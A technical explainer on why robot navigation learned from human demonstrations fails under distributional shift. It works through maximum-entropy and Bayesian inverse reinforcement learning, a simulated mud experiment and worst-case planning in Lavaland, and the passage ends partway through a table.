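# Why learning from demonstration fails under distributional shift: unseen features, uncertain rewards and unsafe navigation

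## How a robot learns to navigate from demonstrations

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a robot a task from recordings of an expert, usually a person, doing it. Each recording, called a *demonstration*, contains the expert's trajectory, which is the sequence of situations the expert encountered and the action they chose in each. In navigation, someone drives the robot by remote control for a while, and the robot must then find its own way to other goals, often in places where nobody has driven it.

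Engineers use demonstrations to avoid having to specify numerically what the robot should value. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that such an objective is hard to write well and that an optimiser can exploit a badly written one in ways nobody intended. Learning by trial and error still requires an objective, and the trials may be dangerous. A person can instead demonstrate sensible driving for the robot to record, without having to define it in a formula.

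However, a few drives cover only a few places. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the situations a robot meets in training and those it meets in use. The robot may meet new terrain, a new road layout, or just a position half a metre to the left of anywhere the expert drove. The harm this does depends on what the robot learned from the recordings.

### States, features and costmaps

A *state*, s, describes the robot's situation at one moment. For a ground robot, it is often just the map grid cell the robot occupies. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state. Roboticists usually define both within a Markov decision process. This model also includes the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a *reward* for each state, a number that is high where the robot should be and low where it should not be. The best policy has the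 highest expected total reward.

Nobody can set a separate reward for every cell of every map, so the reward goes through *features*, measured properties of a state that recur from place to place. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, use terrain types. Their robot's perception software labels camera images as grass, asphalt and so on, and accumulates the labels into one grid per terrain, which marks the cells where that terrain is present. The reward of a state is then a weighted sum:

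R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values at s, and w holds one *reward weight* per feature, a number for how good or bad that feature is. The reward of a trajectory ξ is the sum of the rewards of its states. This equals w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) is the trajectory's *feature counts*, such as the number of road cells and grass cells it crosses. Two routes with the same feature counts therefore earn the same reward, even if they pass through different places.

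The software uses the weights to build a *costmap*, a grid giving the cost of crossing each piece of ground. It multiplies each terrain's grid by that terrain's weight, adds the grids together and reverses the sign, since a planner minimises cost while a policy maximises reward. The route planner then searches the costmap for the path to the goal with the lowest total cost. Ellis and colleagues lay the costmap over a second grid that marks obstacles.

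*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-road system that still uses this arrangement, turning sensor data into a map, the map into costs and the costs into a plan. The map covers 100 by 100 metres in cells 40 centimetres wide. A neural network replaces the weighted sum and computes a cost and a maximum speed for every cell from inputs that include terrain shape and dozens of image features. A weighted sum is less capable but easier to inspect, because a reader can check whether the weight on grass makes sense.

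### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Behaviour cloning is the direct way to learn. It treats the demonstrations as a pile of pairs, a state s and the expert's action a, and adjusts the parameters θ of a policy until its predictions match:

minimise over θ: the sum of ℓ(π_θ(s), a) over all recorded pairs

where ℓ measures the discrepancy between the predicted and the recorded action, for instance the squared difference in steering angle. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives simplicity as the method's main advantage: it needs neither a reward nor any knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. It also scales. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe modern large-scale robot control as based mainly on behaviour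 cloning and imitation learning.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward that would explain the demonstrations and then plans with that reward. Most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward's weights and working out how a robot with those weights would behave, until the behaviour resembles the expert's. The second step takes a lot of computation and requires either a model of the environment or the chance to act in it.

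An example from Gammelli and colleagues shows the advantage of inferring a reward before planning. A robot must cross a city quickly, and an expert has supplied some routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which is no help at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL may instead find that the expert's routes favour roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and a planner can look for such roads in any district. Because the reward is defined on features, it also applies in new places, as long as the robot has learned weights for the features found there.

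### The maximum-entropy model

People do not drive perfectly, so an IRL method needs some account of how a reward produces imperfect behaviour. The most widely used one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their model the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

The divisor Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all possible trajectories, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. Where actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues approximate the distribution by also multiplying by the transition probabilities. The method is called maximum entropy because, of the many distributions over routes that would reproduce the expert's average feature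 counts, this one has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference between routes beyond what the counts require.

Learning means finding the weights under which the demonstrations are most probable. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The average log-probability of a demonstration is then

L(w) = w·φ̃ − log Z(w)

The derivative of the first term is φ̃. The derivative of log Z(w) works out to the average of φ(ξ) over all routes, each weighted by its probability under the present w. The gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is therefore

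∇L(w) = φ̃ − Σ P(ξ | w) φ(ξ)

or *demonstrated feature counts minus expected feature counts*. If the expert drove on more road than the model expects, the weight on road goes up; if the expert drove on less grass, the weight on grass goes down. Learning stops when the two sets of counts agree.

As an example of this rule, suppose a map has only two routes from start to goal, each eight cells long. Route A is all road. Route B has five cells of road and three of grass. The expert always takes A. With all weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one half, so the expected counts are 6.5 cells of road and 1.5 of grass, while the demonstrations contain 8 and 0. The gradient is therefore +1.5 for road and −1.5 for grass. When the weights reach +1 and −1, route A has a probability of 99.75 per cent and the gradient is close to zero.

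A real map has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts with one backward and one forward pass over the states. They tested the method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type and number of lanes. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a rule that always predicts the fastest route. Training and test trips came from the same taxis and the same streets, so the experiment tests the method where distributional shift is small.

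TravSUITE still learns its costs this way. Over stretches of 50 metres, Triest and colleagues compare the cells the expert's vehicle visited with those on the planner's route. They lower the costs in the costmap where the expert went, raise them where only the planner's route went, and pass the correction back into the neural network.

### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

In IRL, any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Collecting more data from the same environment may not remove it, however much is collected. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so the expert's behaviour is optimal. Doubling every weight in the reward also leaves the best route unchanged.

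The maximum-entropy model resolves those two cases. With zero weights, it would predict that the expert takes routes A and B equally often, which is false, and doubling the weights changes how often it predicts a mistake. But it can't determine the weight of a feature that the training map lacks. For example, two rewards might agree on road (+1) and grass (−1) but assign water 0 and −10 respectively. Routes A and B are on the small training map above, which has no water, while routes C and D are on a new map that does.

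| Route | Map | Cells crossed | Total reward if water is 0 | Total reward if water is −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | training | 8 road | +8 | +8 |
| B | training | 5 road, 3 grass | +2 | +2 |
| C | new | 6 road, 2 water | +6 | −14 |
| D | new | 5 road, 3 grass | +2 | +2 |

The two rewards give identical totals on the training map, so they produce identical routes, and no number of further drives there could distinguish them. On the new map, the robot goes through the water if the water weight is above −2 and across the grass if it is below. The demonstrations contain no evidence about which side of −2 is right.

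The demonstrated count of water is zero, and so is the expected count, because no route on the training map crosses any. The gradient for water is the difference between these counts, so it is zero at every step and the weight on water stays wherever the programmer initialised it. Ellis and colleagues introduce the problem with a similar example, in which water is missing from the training terrain, and then observe it with mud in a simulated village. If the initial weight is zero, the robot ranks water, which it has never encountered, above grass, because the expert's avoidance of grass has pushed the weight on grass below zero.

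The outcome would differ if the training map had contained water and the expert had driven around it. The model would then assign some probability to routes that cross the water, but no demonstration would cross it, so the gradient would lower water's weight. A feature missing from every demonstrated route can still receive a sensible weight, but only if the training map contained it and the expert could have crossed it.

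The reward functions that explain the demonstrations equally well are the *compatible rewards*, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, and others call the feasible set. More varied data can shrink this set. Even perfect knowledge of the expert's optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for a class of models close to the maximum-entropy one, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. In the water example, that would mean recording the expert on a map where water offers a short cut.

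When no more data is to be had, the robot must still take some route, and Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing ways of choosing into three groups:

- *Best-case* methods plan with whichever compatible reward the algorithm happens to find. If that reward gives water a weight of 0, the robot drives in.
- *Worst-case* methods choose the behaviour whose loss is smallest under the least favourable compatible reward. Taking route C when water is really −10 costs 16 units of reward compared with route D, while taking D when water is really 0 costs only 4, so the robot takes the grass.
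- *Average-case* methods give each compatible reward a probability and minimise the expected loss, which Lazzati and Metelli show to be the same as planning with the average reward. At even odds the average weight on water is −5, and the robot again takes the grass.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging because they find the best-case approach too optimistic and think the worst-case approach can be too cautious. But the result of averaging depends on the probabilities assigned to the rewards. In the example, averaging sends the robot through the water if the −10 reward is given a probability below one in five. No choice of probabilities is obviously neutral. The usual choice spreads them evenly over all rewards between −1 and +1, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favour some expert policies over others before the robot has seen any demonstrations. They propose a different distribution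 that removes this bias in the training environment.

### Three kinds of shift

**A new feature appears** when a robot trained on road and grass comes to a pond. This affects IRL because the demonstrations don't determine the new feature's weight, so rewards that fit them equally well can have different weights for it. Planning can make the error worse, because a planner searches the whole map for high-reward terrain and will take a detour to cross dangerous ground if its reward is too high. Behaviour cloning is also affected, but less predictably. The network still produces an action for an input unlike any in its training data, and no recorded example constrains that action.

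A robot can fail when features that always appeared together in its demonstrations no longer do, such as when every paved road in the demonstrations was flat and the robot now faces a steep one. Behaviour cloning is especially prone to this failure because any input that predicts the expert's action will reduce the training error, whether or not the expert was responding to it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It scores well on the recordings but drives badly, because on the road the light comes on only after the network itself has braked. A second network, trained with the dashboard masked, drives well. Manipulation robots can fail in the same way. In *CIVIL*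 (2025), the cup that a robot must grasp always stands next to a bowl during training, and the robot may learn to locate the bowl.

Tests on held-out recordings do not reveal the fault, because the misleading association holds there too. De Haan and colleagues cite results from a realistic driving simulator in which one policy also received the car's recent path as input. It predicted the expert's actions better than a policy without that input, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when the two policies drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and needed more than twice as many interventions. Park and Levine list heavy dependence on the choice of input features among the persistent puzzles of behaviour cloning, and note that more data does not necessarily reduce it.

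IRL has a similar problem. If "paved" and "flat" have equal counts on every training route, the gradient changes their weights by the same amount at every step, and the demonstrations determine only the sum of the two weights. If both weights start at zero, each ends up as half of that sum. A steep paved road then gets half the value of a flat paved one, even if the expert cared only about the paving or only about the slope.

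A policy's own errors can carry the robot to states the expert never visited. For example, a robot in a corridor may drift closer to the wall than where any demonstration began. The robot causes this shift itself, without any change in the environment. Behaviour cloning is vulnerable because it fits the policy only on the expert's states, so a small mistake leads to a less familiar state, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. Gammelli and colleagues describe the standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the policy is retrained on the old and new data together. This requires the expert to remain available.

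It is unclear whether enough ordinary demonstrations can replace such corrections. Park and Levine built a simulator that generates unlimited fresh demonstrations. On two of its manipulation tasks, policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did not. Accumulating error would explain the difference, since a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. However, Park and Levine cite an experiment that counts against this explanation. In it, a policy that still chose every action separately, but from slightly old observations, matched the policies that commit in advance.

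A robot that plans with an inferred reward is less exposed to its own errors. If it drifts to an unfamiliar position near the wall, the planner computes a new route over the same costmap with the same weights. This helps only while the robot stays on ground whose features have well-founded weights. If it drifts off the road into a ditch full of water, the planner needs a weight for water, which training never adjusted.

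## A simulated robot meets mud that no demonstration contained

Ellis and colleagues tested the problem of the missing water using mud. In a three-dimensional simulation of a village, a person drove a robot by remote control and kept almost entirely to the asphalt. The training area contained asphalt and grass but no mud. The robot then had to reach goals in three test scenarios that contained mud, with five runs in each. Its perception software could already recognise mud and mark it on the map, so the robot lacked only a weight for mud.

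### How mud came to rank above grass

The baseline, maximum-entropy IRL, gave grass a weight of −0.304 and mud a weight of 0.000. The grass weight is negative because the person avoided grass. The mud weight stayed at its starting value because its gradient was zero throughout training, as it was for water in the earlier example.

The planner therefore preferred mud to grass. If the person had avoided grass more consistently, this preference would have been stronger, because the weight on grass would have fallen further and made mud look even better by comparison.

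The robot would have behaved differently with a different starting weight. The baseline follows the system in *Robot navigation from human demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2019), which starts each weight at a random number between −5 and 5. Under that scheme, an unseen terrain has an even chance of a positive weight.

Wigness and colleagues saw the same failure outdoors with a real wheeled robot, which had learned to follow the edge of a road from four demonstrations. They then added a new feature to its map, circles marking places that were dangerous to cross. No demonstration had included such a circle, and the robot planned a route straight through one. A person took over and drove around the circles twice, the software retrained for at most 30 seconds, and the new routes avoided them. More demonstrations can therefore fix this failure quickly, provided that someone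 is watching and sees the bad route in time. Ellis and colleagues wanted a robot that would be careful without extra demonstrations.

### A probability for every candidate reward

Maximum-entropy training returns one list of weights, and nothing in the list distinguishes a weight learned from evidence from one that never moved. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps many candidate rewards and gives each a probability. It uses Bayes' theorem:

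P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) × P(w)

Here D is the set of demonstrations. The *prior*, P(w), is the probability of the weights w before anyone has driven. The *likelihood*, P(D | w), is the probability of the recorded driving if the expert's weights were w. The *posterior*, P(w | D), is the probability of w given the recorded driving. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the total of that product over all candidate weights.

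Ellis and colleagues let each of the three terrains take one of four weights, −2, −1, 0 or 1. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate weight vectors, few enough for a computer to score every one.

The maximum-entropy model supplies the likelihood, since it gives the probability of a whole route under any weights. Ramachandran and Amir instead assign probabilities to single actions, and an action's probability rises exponentially with the total reward the expert could still collect after taking it. Ziebart and colleagues show how the two models differ with an example in which three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them begin with the same turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, while the action model gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, the action model's predictions matched 77.3 per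 cent of the distance driven, slightly less than the maximum-entropy model's.

Neither version helps with mud, because no route on the training map crosses any. Two vectors that agree on asphalt and grass have the same likelihood, even if one gives mud −2 and the other +1. Any information about mud in the posterior must come from the prior and the choice of candidates.

Ellis and colleagues try two priors. The uniform prior gives all 64 vectors the same probability. The other uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over proportions that add up to one, whose parameters, α, let a designer favour some combinations in advance. They do not report their α values, so nobody can recompute what this prior contributed.

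**The entropy of each terrain.** To find the probability that mud's weight is −2, the algorithm adds up the posterior probabilities of all the vectors in which mud has −2. It does the same for the other three values. The result is mud's *marginal* distribution, p(v), and its entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) / log 4

H is 1 if the four values are equally probable and 0 if one value is certain. (As printed, the paper's equation divides by the logarithm of the number of reward functions. With 64 of those, H could never exceed one third, whereas the reported entropies are close to 1, so the divisor must have been log 4.)

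Ellis and colleagues give a terrain the lowest candidate weight, −2, if its entropy is above a threshold of 0.99. Otherwise, they use its posterior mean, the average of the four values weighted by their probabilities. Each terrain then has one weight, so an ordinary route planner can use the resulting costmap. Inverse reward design, an earlier method, keeps a collection of possible rewards during planning, which takes more computation.

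### Less mud and longer routes

Both versions of the method reduced the time spent in mud in every scenario:

| Scenario | Maximum-entropy IRL | Uniform prior | Dirichlet prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.209 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |

In scenarios 2 and 3, the robot stayed out of the mud altogether. In scenario 1, the uniform prior cut the time spent in the mud by a third, and the Dirichlet prior cut it by four fifths.

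In scenario 2, avoiding the mud lengthened the robot's route from the baseline's 267 to 436, an increase of 63 per cent. The detour is worthwhile if mud would trap the robot, but not if it would only dirty the wheels.

The route in scenario 1 still included some mud, possibly because a costmap penalizes terrain without forbidding it. Suppose, for example, that the software makes all costs positive by subtracting each weight from 2. An asphalt cell with a weight of +1 then costs 1, and a mud cell with a weight of −2 costs 4. The planner would cross up to 40 cells of asphalt to avoid ten cells of mud, but it would go through the mud if the detour were any longer.

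### Why the robot avoided the mud

Mud's entropy was 0.981, just under the threshold of 0.99, so the rule for uncertain terrain never applied to it and does not explain these results. The robot used the posterior mean, −0.687, instead. The paper's title includes "risk averse", but using the posterior mean is what Lazzati and Metelli call an average-case method.

Since the driving contained no evidence about mud, the −0.687 must come from somewhere else. A short calculation with the uniform prior shows where. Suppose that the driving settles the weight of asphalt at +1, the top of the range. This leaves 16 combinations of a grass weight and a mud weight. Leave out the combination in which all three terrains have +1, because it expresses no preference between them, and 15 remain. Mud has −2 in four of these, −1 in four, 0 in four and +1 in only three. If all 15 are equally probable, mud's average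 weight is

(4 × (−2) + 4 × (−1) + 4 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 15 = −0.6

So the list of candidates alone gets most of the way to −0.687, before the robot has learned anything about grass.

The evidence about grass can account for the rest. The omitted combination gives grass +1, so omitting it removes more probability if the driving makes that weight more likely. If a grass weight of +1 has 44.3 per cent of the likelihood, mud's four values have probabilities of 0.281, 0.281, 0.281 and 0.157, with a mean of −0.687 and an entropy of 0.981. Adjusting this one number reproduces both reported figures, which is good evidence that the calculation resembles what the software did. If the omitted combination were restored, mud's mean would be exactly −0.5 and its entropy exactly 1, and the rule would have applied.

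#### What depends on the range of weights

Mud's weight is negative because the candidate values run further below zero than above it. The same calculation with other ranges, again with asphalt at the top value and the all-equal combination left out, gives different answers:

| Candidate values | Mud's average weight without any evidence |
|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0, 1 | −0.6 |
| −1, 0, 1 | −0.125 |
| −1, 0, 1, 2 | +0.4 |

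Other Bayesian methods use a prior centred on zero, so an unseen feature has an average weight of exactly zero, the same as in the baseline. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an example from outside robotics, infers the reward behind a language model's behaviour by comparing its answers with those of a version that wasn't trained on that reward. Each weight has a bell-shaped prior with mean zero. If a feature never differs between the two sets of answers, its posterior is the same as its prior. An auditor can tell from the posterior's wide spread that the weight is uncertain, but the last stage of the method trains a model on the posterior mean alone, so the feature counts as neutral.

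Mud ranks below asphalt whatever the range of the weights, because the demonstrated driving pushes asphalt's weight to the top of the range, while the weight of a terrain without evidence averages out near the middle. A robot with these weights will therefore prefer familiar good ground to unfamiliar ground, other things being equal. The baseline will do so only if its starting value for the unfamiliar ground happens to be low enough.

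Whether mud also ranks below grass depends on how strong the evidence against grass is. In this calculation, mud's mean is lower than grass's only if the likelihood puts the average weight of grass above −0.5, the middle of the range. The driving in the experiment was apparently weak evidence against grass, since it left a substantial probability that grass was as good as asphalt. If the person had repeatedly driven around grass that offered a shortcut, grass's mean might have fallen to −1.5. Mud's mean would have stayed near −0.5, and averaging would have ranked mud above grass, repeating the baseline's mistake.

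The rule would help if the driving ruled out a weight of +1 for grass, because the omitted combination would already have zero probability. Mud's entropy would then rise to 1, and the rule would lower mud's weight to −2, so mud couldn't rank above grass. The rule is a sensible safeguard, but the experiment did not test it on mud.

#### What depends on the threshold

Lowering the threshold to 0.95 makes the rule apply to mud, but also to grass, whose entropy is above 0.95 too. Both terrains then get −2, so the planner crosses whichever gives the shorter route, even though the demonstrations showed a person avoiding grass and included no mud.

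A threshold separates the two terrains only if it falls between their entropies, which are close together. If the likelihood is as calculated above, grass's entropy cannot exceed 0.973, so a threshold of 0.98 would have given −2 to mud alone, but nobody could have chosen that number in advance without knowing the answer.

The gap is small because entropy changes little when a distribution is close to even. With probabilities of 0.37, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.21, one value is clearly more likely than the others, yet the entropy is 0.97. A terrain that the demonstrations are informative about can therefore have an entropy of 0.97, just below the 0.98 of a terrain they contain nothing about.

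Entropy also doesn't depend on the values themselves. An even split between −2 and +1 has the same entropy, 0.5, as an even split between 0 and +1, although the first terrain could be a serious hazard and the second is at worst neutral. Conditional value at risk, which averages the worst outcomes, distinguishes them.

### What the simulation made easy

The largest simplification in the simulation is the ready-made mud detector, which let the robot recognize mud even though it did not know mud's value. In the system of Wigness and colleagues, a classifier labels the pixels of each camera image, and each cell of the map takes the label with the most votes. Such a classifier chooses only among the labels it was given. If mud is not one of them, muddy cells are labeled as grass, road or some other familiar terrain, and the robot applies that terrain's weight. The entropy calculation does not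 flag the mud, because the map contains no new label. The method can detect that a terrain's value is unknown only if another component first recognizes the terrain as unfamiliar.

The simulated labels were also perfect, unlike real ones. At one of the nine sites where Wigness and colleagues tested road-edge driving, the robot left the road during a trial because its map showed no grass beside the road. Its path at that site was on average 4.2 metres from the human driver's, compared with 3.2 metres for a planner that ignored terrain. Wigness and colleagues suspect that the site's narrow road and sparse grass were to blame. At the other eight sites, learned terrain weights brought the robot closer to the human path on average. A learned costmap still helps if labels are only occasionally wrong, but a single missed patch of mud may be enough to get the robot into trouble.

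Ellis and colleagues also gave the robot a map in advance, so the planner could compare a muddy route with a dry one before the robot set out. The outdoor trials by Wigness and colleagues had a similar advantage, because a person first drove between the two points and filled in the map. A robot exploring on its own may see the mud only when it is a few metres away, after passing the turning for the dry road.

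The mud experiment used only a simulated robot, with fifteen test runs per method in one simulated village. These runs are enough to show that the baseline fails and that lower weights prevent most of the damage, but not how often a physical robot would avoid real hazards.

### How far Bayesian IRL had scaled by 2026

Scoring every candidate works for three terrains. But four possible weights for each of ten features would give 1,048,576 candidates, and TravSUITE's costs depend on dozens of image features. Each candidate also requires its own planning computation, because the likelihood depends on which routes or actions would be good under that candidate's weights.

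The traditional solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. The algorithm makes a small random change to the weights and compares the posterior probability before and after. It always accepts a change that raises the probability, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. After many steps, the weights it has visited form a sample from the posterior. This avoids listing all the candidates, but every step still involves planning.

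The computing time is noticeable even in small problems. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) used a 10-by-10 grid with 16 features and 20 demonstrations from two simulated experts, one attracted to red objects and the other to blue. The algorithm had to infer both the number of experts and each one's preferences. It assigned every demonstration to the right expert, and a run took 134 seconds.

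It recovered the weights much less accurately. After scaling all weight vectors to length one, Katupilla and Lakshminath report an average distance of 1.355 between the true and recovered vectors, close to the 1.414 between two vectors at right angles, which have nothing in common. One obstacle resembled the missing mud, in that the randomly generated grid contained no blue objects, so the second expert's liking for blue could not affect its behaviour and only its dislike of red was visible. Using eight processors made the sampler 4.79 times as fast, but its score for sorting the demonstrations fell from 0.80 to 0.14 because the merging step often treated one expert as several.

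Variational inference is faster. It assumes that the posterior has a simple shape, usually a bell curve described by a mean and a spread, and adjusts these by gradient descent until the curve fits. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with a way of avoiding repeated planning. Their neural network estimates *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Finding Q-values from rewards requires planning, but finding rewards from Q-values takes one line:

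R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q at the next state)

where γ, a number below one, is the discount on later rewards. The network gives each Q-value a mean and a spread, and the equation converts these into a mean and a spread for each reward.

Bajgar and colleagues checked the result on 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells, small enough for sampling to serve as a reference. A 90 per cent interval should contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time, and theirs contained it in 90.1 per cent of states. The intervals from AVRIL, a variational method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, contained it in 52.1 per cent. Such overconfidence would be harmful in the mud experiment, because a falsely narrow posterior lowers the entropy and keeps the rule from applying.

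The new method also learned two Atari games from raw screen images, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that produces only a single estimate.

In the table of 64 candidates, a terrain without evidence automatically keeps its prior, but a neural network that replaces the table has to learn to be uncertain. Bajgar and colleagues note that their posterior "is trained only where data are provided". They recommend adding trajectories from other sources, such as the robot's own practice runs, and training the network to stay close to the prior on them. If neither the demonstrations nor the added trajectories contain mud, training does not determine how uncertain the network will be about it.

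*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) models a different kind of uncertainty. It treats the reward itself as variable, so the same action in the same place can turn out well on one occasion and badly on another. For example, mud might trap a robot one time in ten. More demonstrations can reduce ignorance about the mud, including how variable it is, but they don't make it less variable. Wu and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot control and on recordings of animal behaviour.

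By then, IRL methods that don't compute a posterior had progressed much further in practical use. Bajgar and colleagues cite Google Maps and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic as examples, and note that such systems generally learn a single estimate of the reward. Their own tests of Bayesian IRL covered larger problems than earlier work on the method had, but took place entirely in grids, simulators and video games.

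## Lavaland: planning when a terrain's reward is unknown

In the mud experiment, the planner received a single reward for mud, the average of its possible rewards. Four years earlier, in *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had kept many candidate rewards and planned for the worst of them. They tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt and grass where lava appears only after training.

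In Lavaland, the robot starts from a handwritten reward instead of a recorded drive. An engineer wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has lawns and dirt paths in mind, so she chooses weights for those and checks that the robot behaves well on a map made of them. When the robot later encounters lava, her weights give the lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes them as written will drive through it whenever that is shorter.

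### A written reward as a set of demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the handwritten reward a *proxy* and treat it as evidence about the *true* reward, which covers everything the engineer cares about, including things she forgot. They assume that engineers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training world, so a proxy is informative only about that world.

To express this as a formula, let w̃ be the proxy's weights and w the true ones. A robot that follows the proxy on the training map produces certain average feature counts, φ̃. The true reward of that behaviour is w·φ̃, and the probability that the engineer writes this proxy grows exponentially with it:

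P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

The number β stands for the engineer's skill. At zero she chooses proxies at random, and at a high value she almost always chooses one that produces the best available behaviour. Bayes' theorem turns the formula round:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The divisor Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the engineer could have written. This is expensive, because finding the feature counts of each proxy means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One computes the sum over a random sample of proxies. The other replaces it with the divisor of the maximum-entropy model, Z(w), which sums over routes:

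P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w·φ̃) / Z(w)]^β

The expression in brackets is the maximum-entropy probability of a route with feature counts φ̃. Raising it to the power β gives the probability of β independent routes with those counts. The software runs the proxy on the training map, treats the resulting behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and applies Bayesian IRL to those demonstrations. A more skilled engineer corresponds to a larger β, and so to more demonstrations. Lavaland is therefore a case of learning from demonstration, and its lessons about planning apply equally to a robot that learned from real drives.

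As with mud, training provides no evidence about lava's weight, so if the prior treats the terrains independently, the posterior for lava equals the prior, whatever weight the engineer wrote. If she left lava at zero by oversight, the model rightly ignores the zero. But it also ignores a deliberate −10, because that weight made no difference to the robot's behaviour in training. Using a designer's warnings about things she cannot test would require a different model.

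### Why the average hides the danger

Choosing the route with the highest expected reward amounts to planning with the average reward, as in the average-case methods described earlier, because a route's reward is a weighted sum:

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

The planner therefore treats a terrain that is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 the same as one that is certainly worth 0.

Bajgar and colleagues show the effect on a small grid where the learner knows every tile's reward almost exactly, except for one. The prior for that tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When the planner uses the posterior mean, the route across the tile is worth 8.0 and the route around it 5.2, so the robot crosses. When the planner values each reward at its mean minus two standard deviations, crossing is worth 2.7 and the robot goes around.

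Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a cruder rule. They sampled weight vectors from the posterior and looked for the route whose lowest reward under any of those vectors was highest.

### The worst case for a route and for each step

The worst case can apply to a whole route, with one weight vector for all of it:

choose ξ to maximise: min over w of w·φ(ξ)

Or the planner can look for the worst weight vector separately at each step:

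choose ξ to maximise: the sum over steps t of [min over w of w·φ(s_t)]

Suppose a map contains lava and quicksand, neither seen in training, and the posterior sample contains only two reward vectors. One gives lava −10 and quicksand +4, and the other swaps these values. A short route crosses one cell of each, and a detour over known ground is worth −8. If the robot considers the worst case over the whole route, the short route is worth −6 under either vector, so the robot takes it. If it considers the worst case at each step, each of the two cells is worth −10, for a total of −20, so it takes the detour.

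In an initial comparison, the step-by-step rule was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is related to the limited number of samples. The whole-route rule captures the danger of several unknown terrains only if a single sampled vector rates all of them badly. For example, suppose each vector has an independent one-in-ten chance of rating any given unknown terrain as terrible. Among 100 vectors, at least one will almost certainly rate lava as terrible, another quicksand and another a third terrain, which is enough for the step-by-step rule. The chance that at least one of the 100 vectors rates all three as terrible is below 10 per cent.

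The step-by-step rule is also easier to compute. Each cell has a fixed worst value, which an ordinary route planner can use as its reward, whereas the whole-route rule requires a linear program. The drawback is that the worst values at different steps may come from rewards that cannot all be true. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) says this kind of planning is done "maybe too pessimistically" and applies one reward to the whole world instead. It can do this because its algorithm searches all the rewards consistent with the demonstrations and does not depend on a sample.

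### What the worst case is measured against

Worst-case planning has a subtler problem that averaging does not. Suppose a robot can turn left or right and two candidate rewards remain. Reward 1 gives 5 for turning left and 2 for turning right. Reward 2 gives 1 for left and 1.5 for right.

| Action | Measured from | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | zero | 5 | 1 | 1 |
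| Right | zero | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
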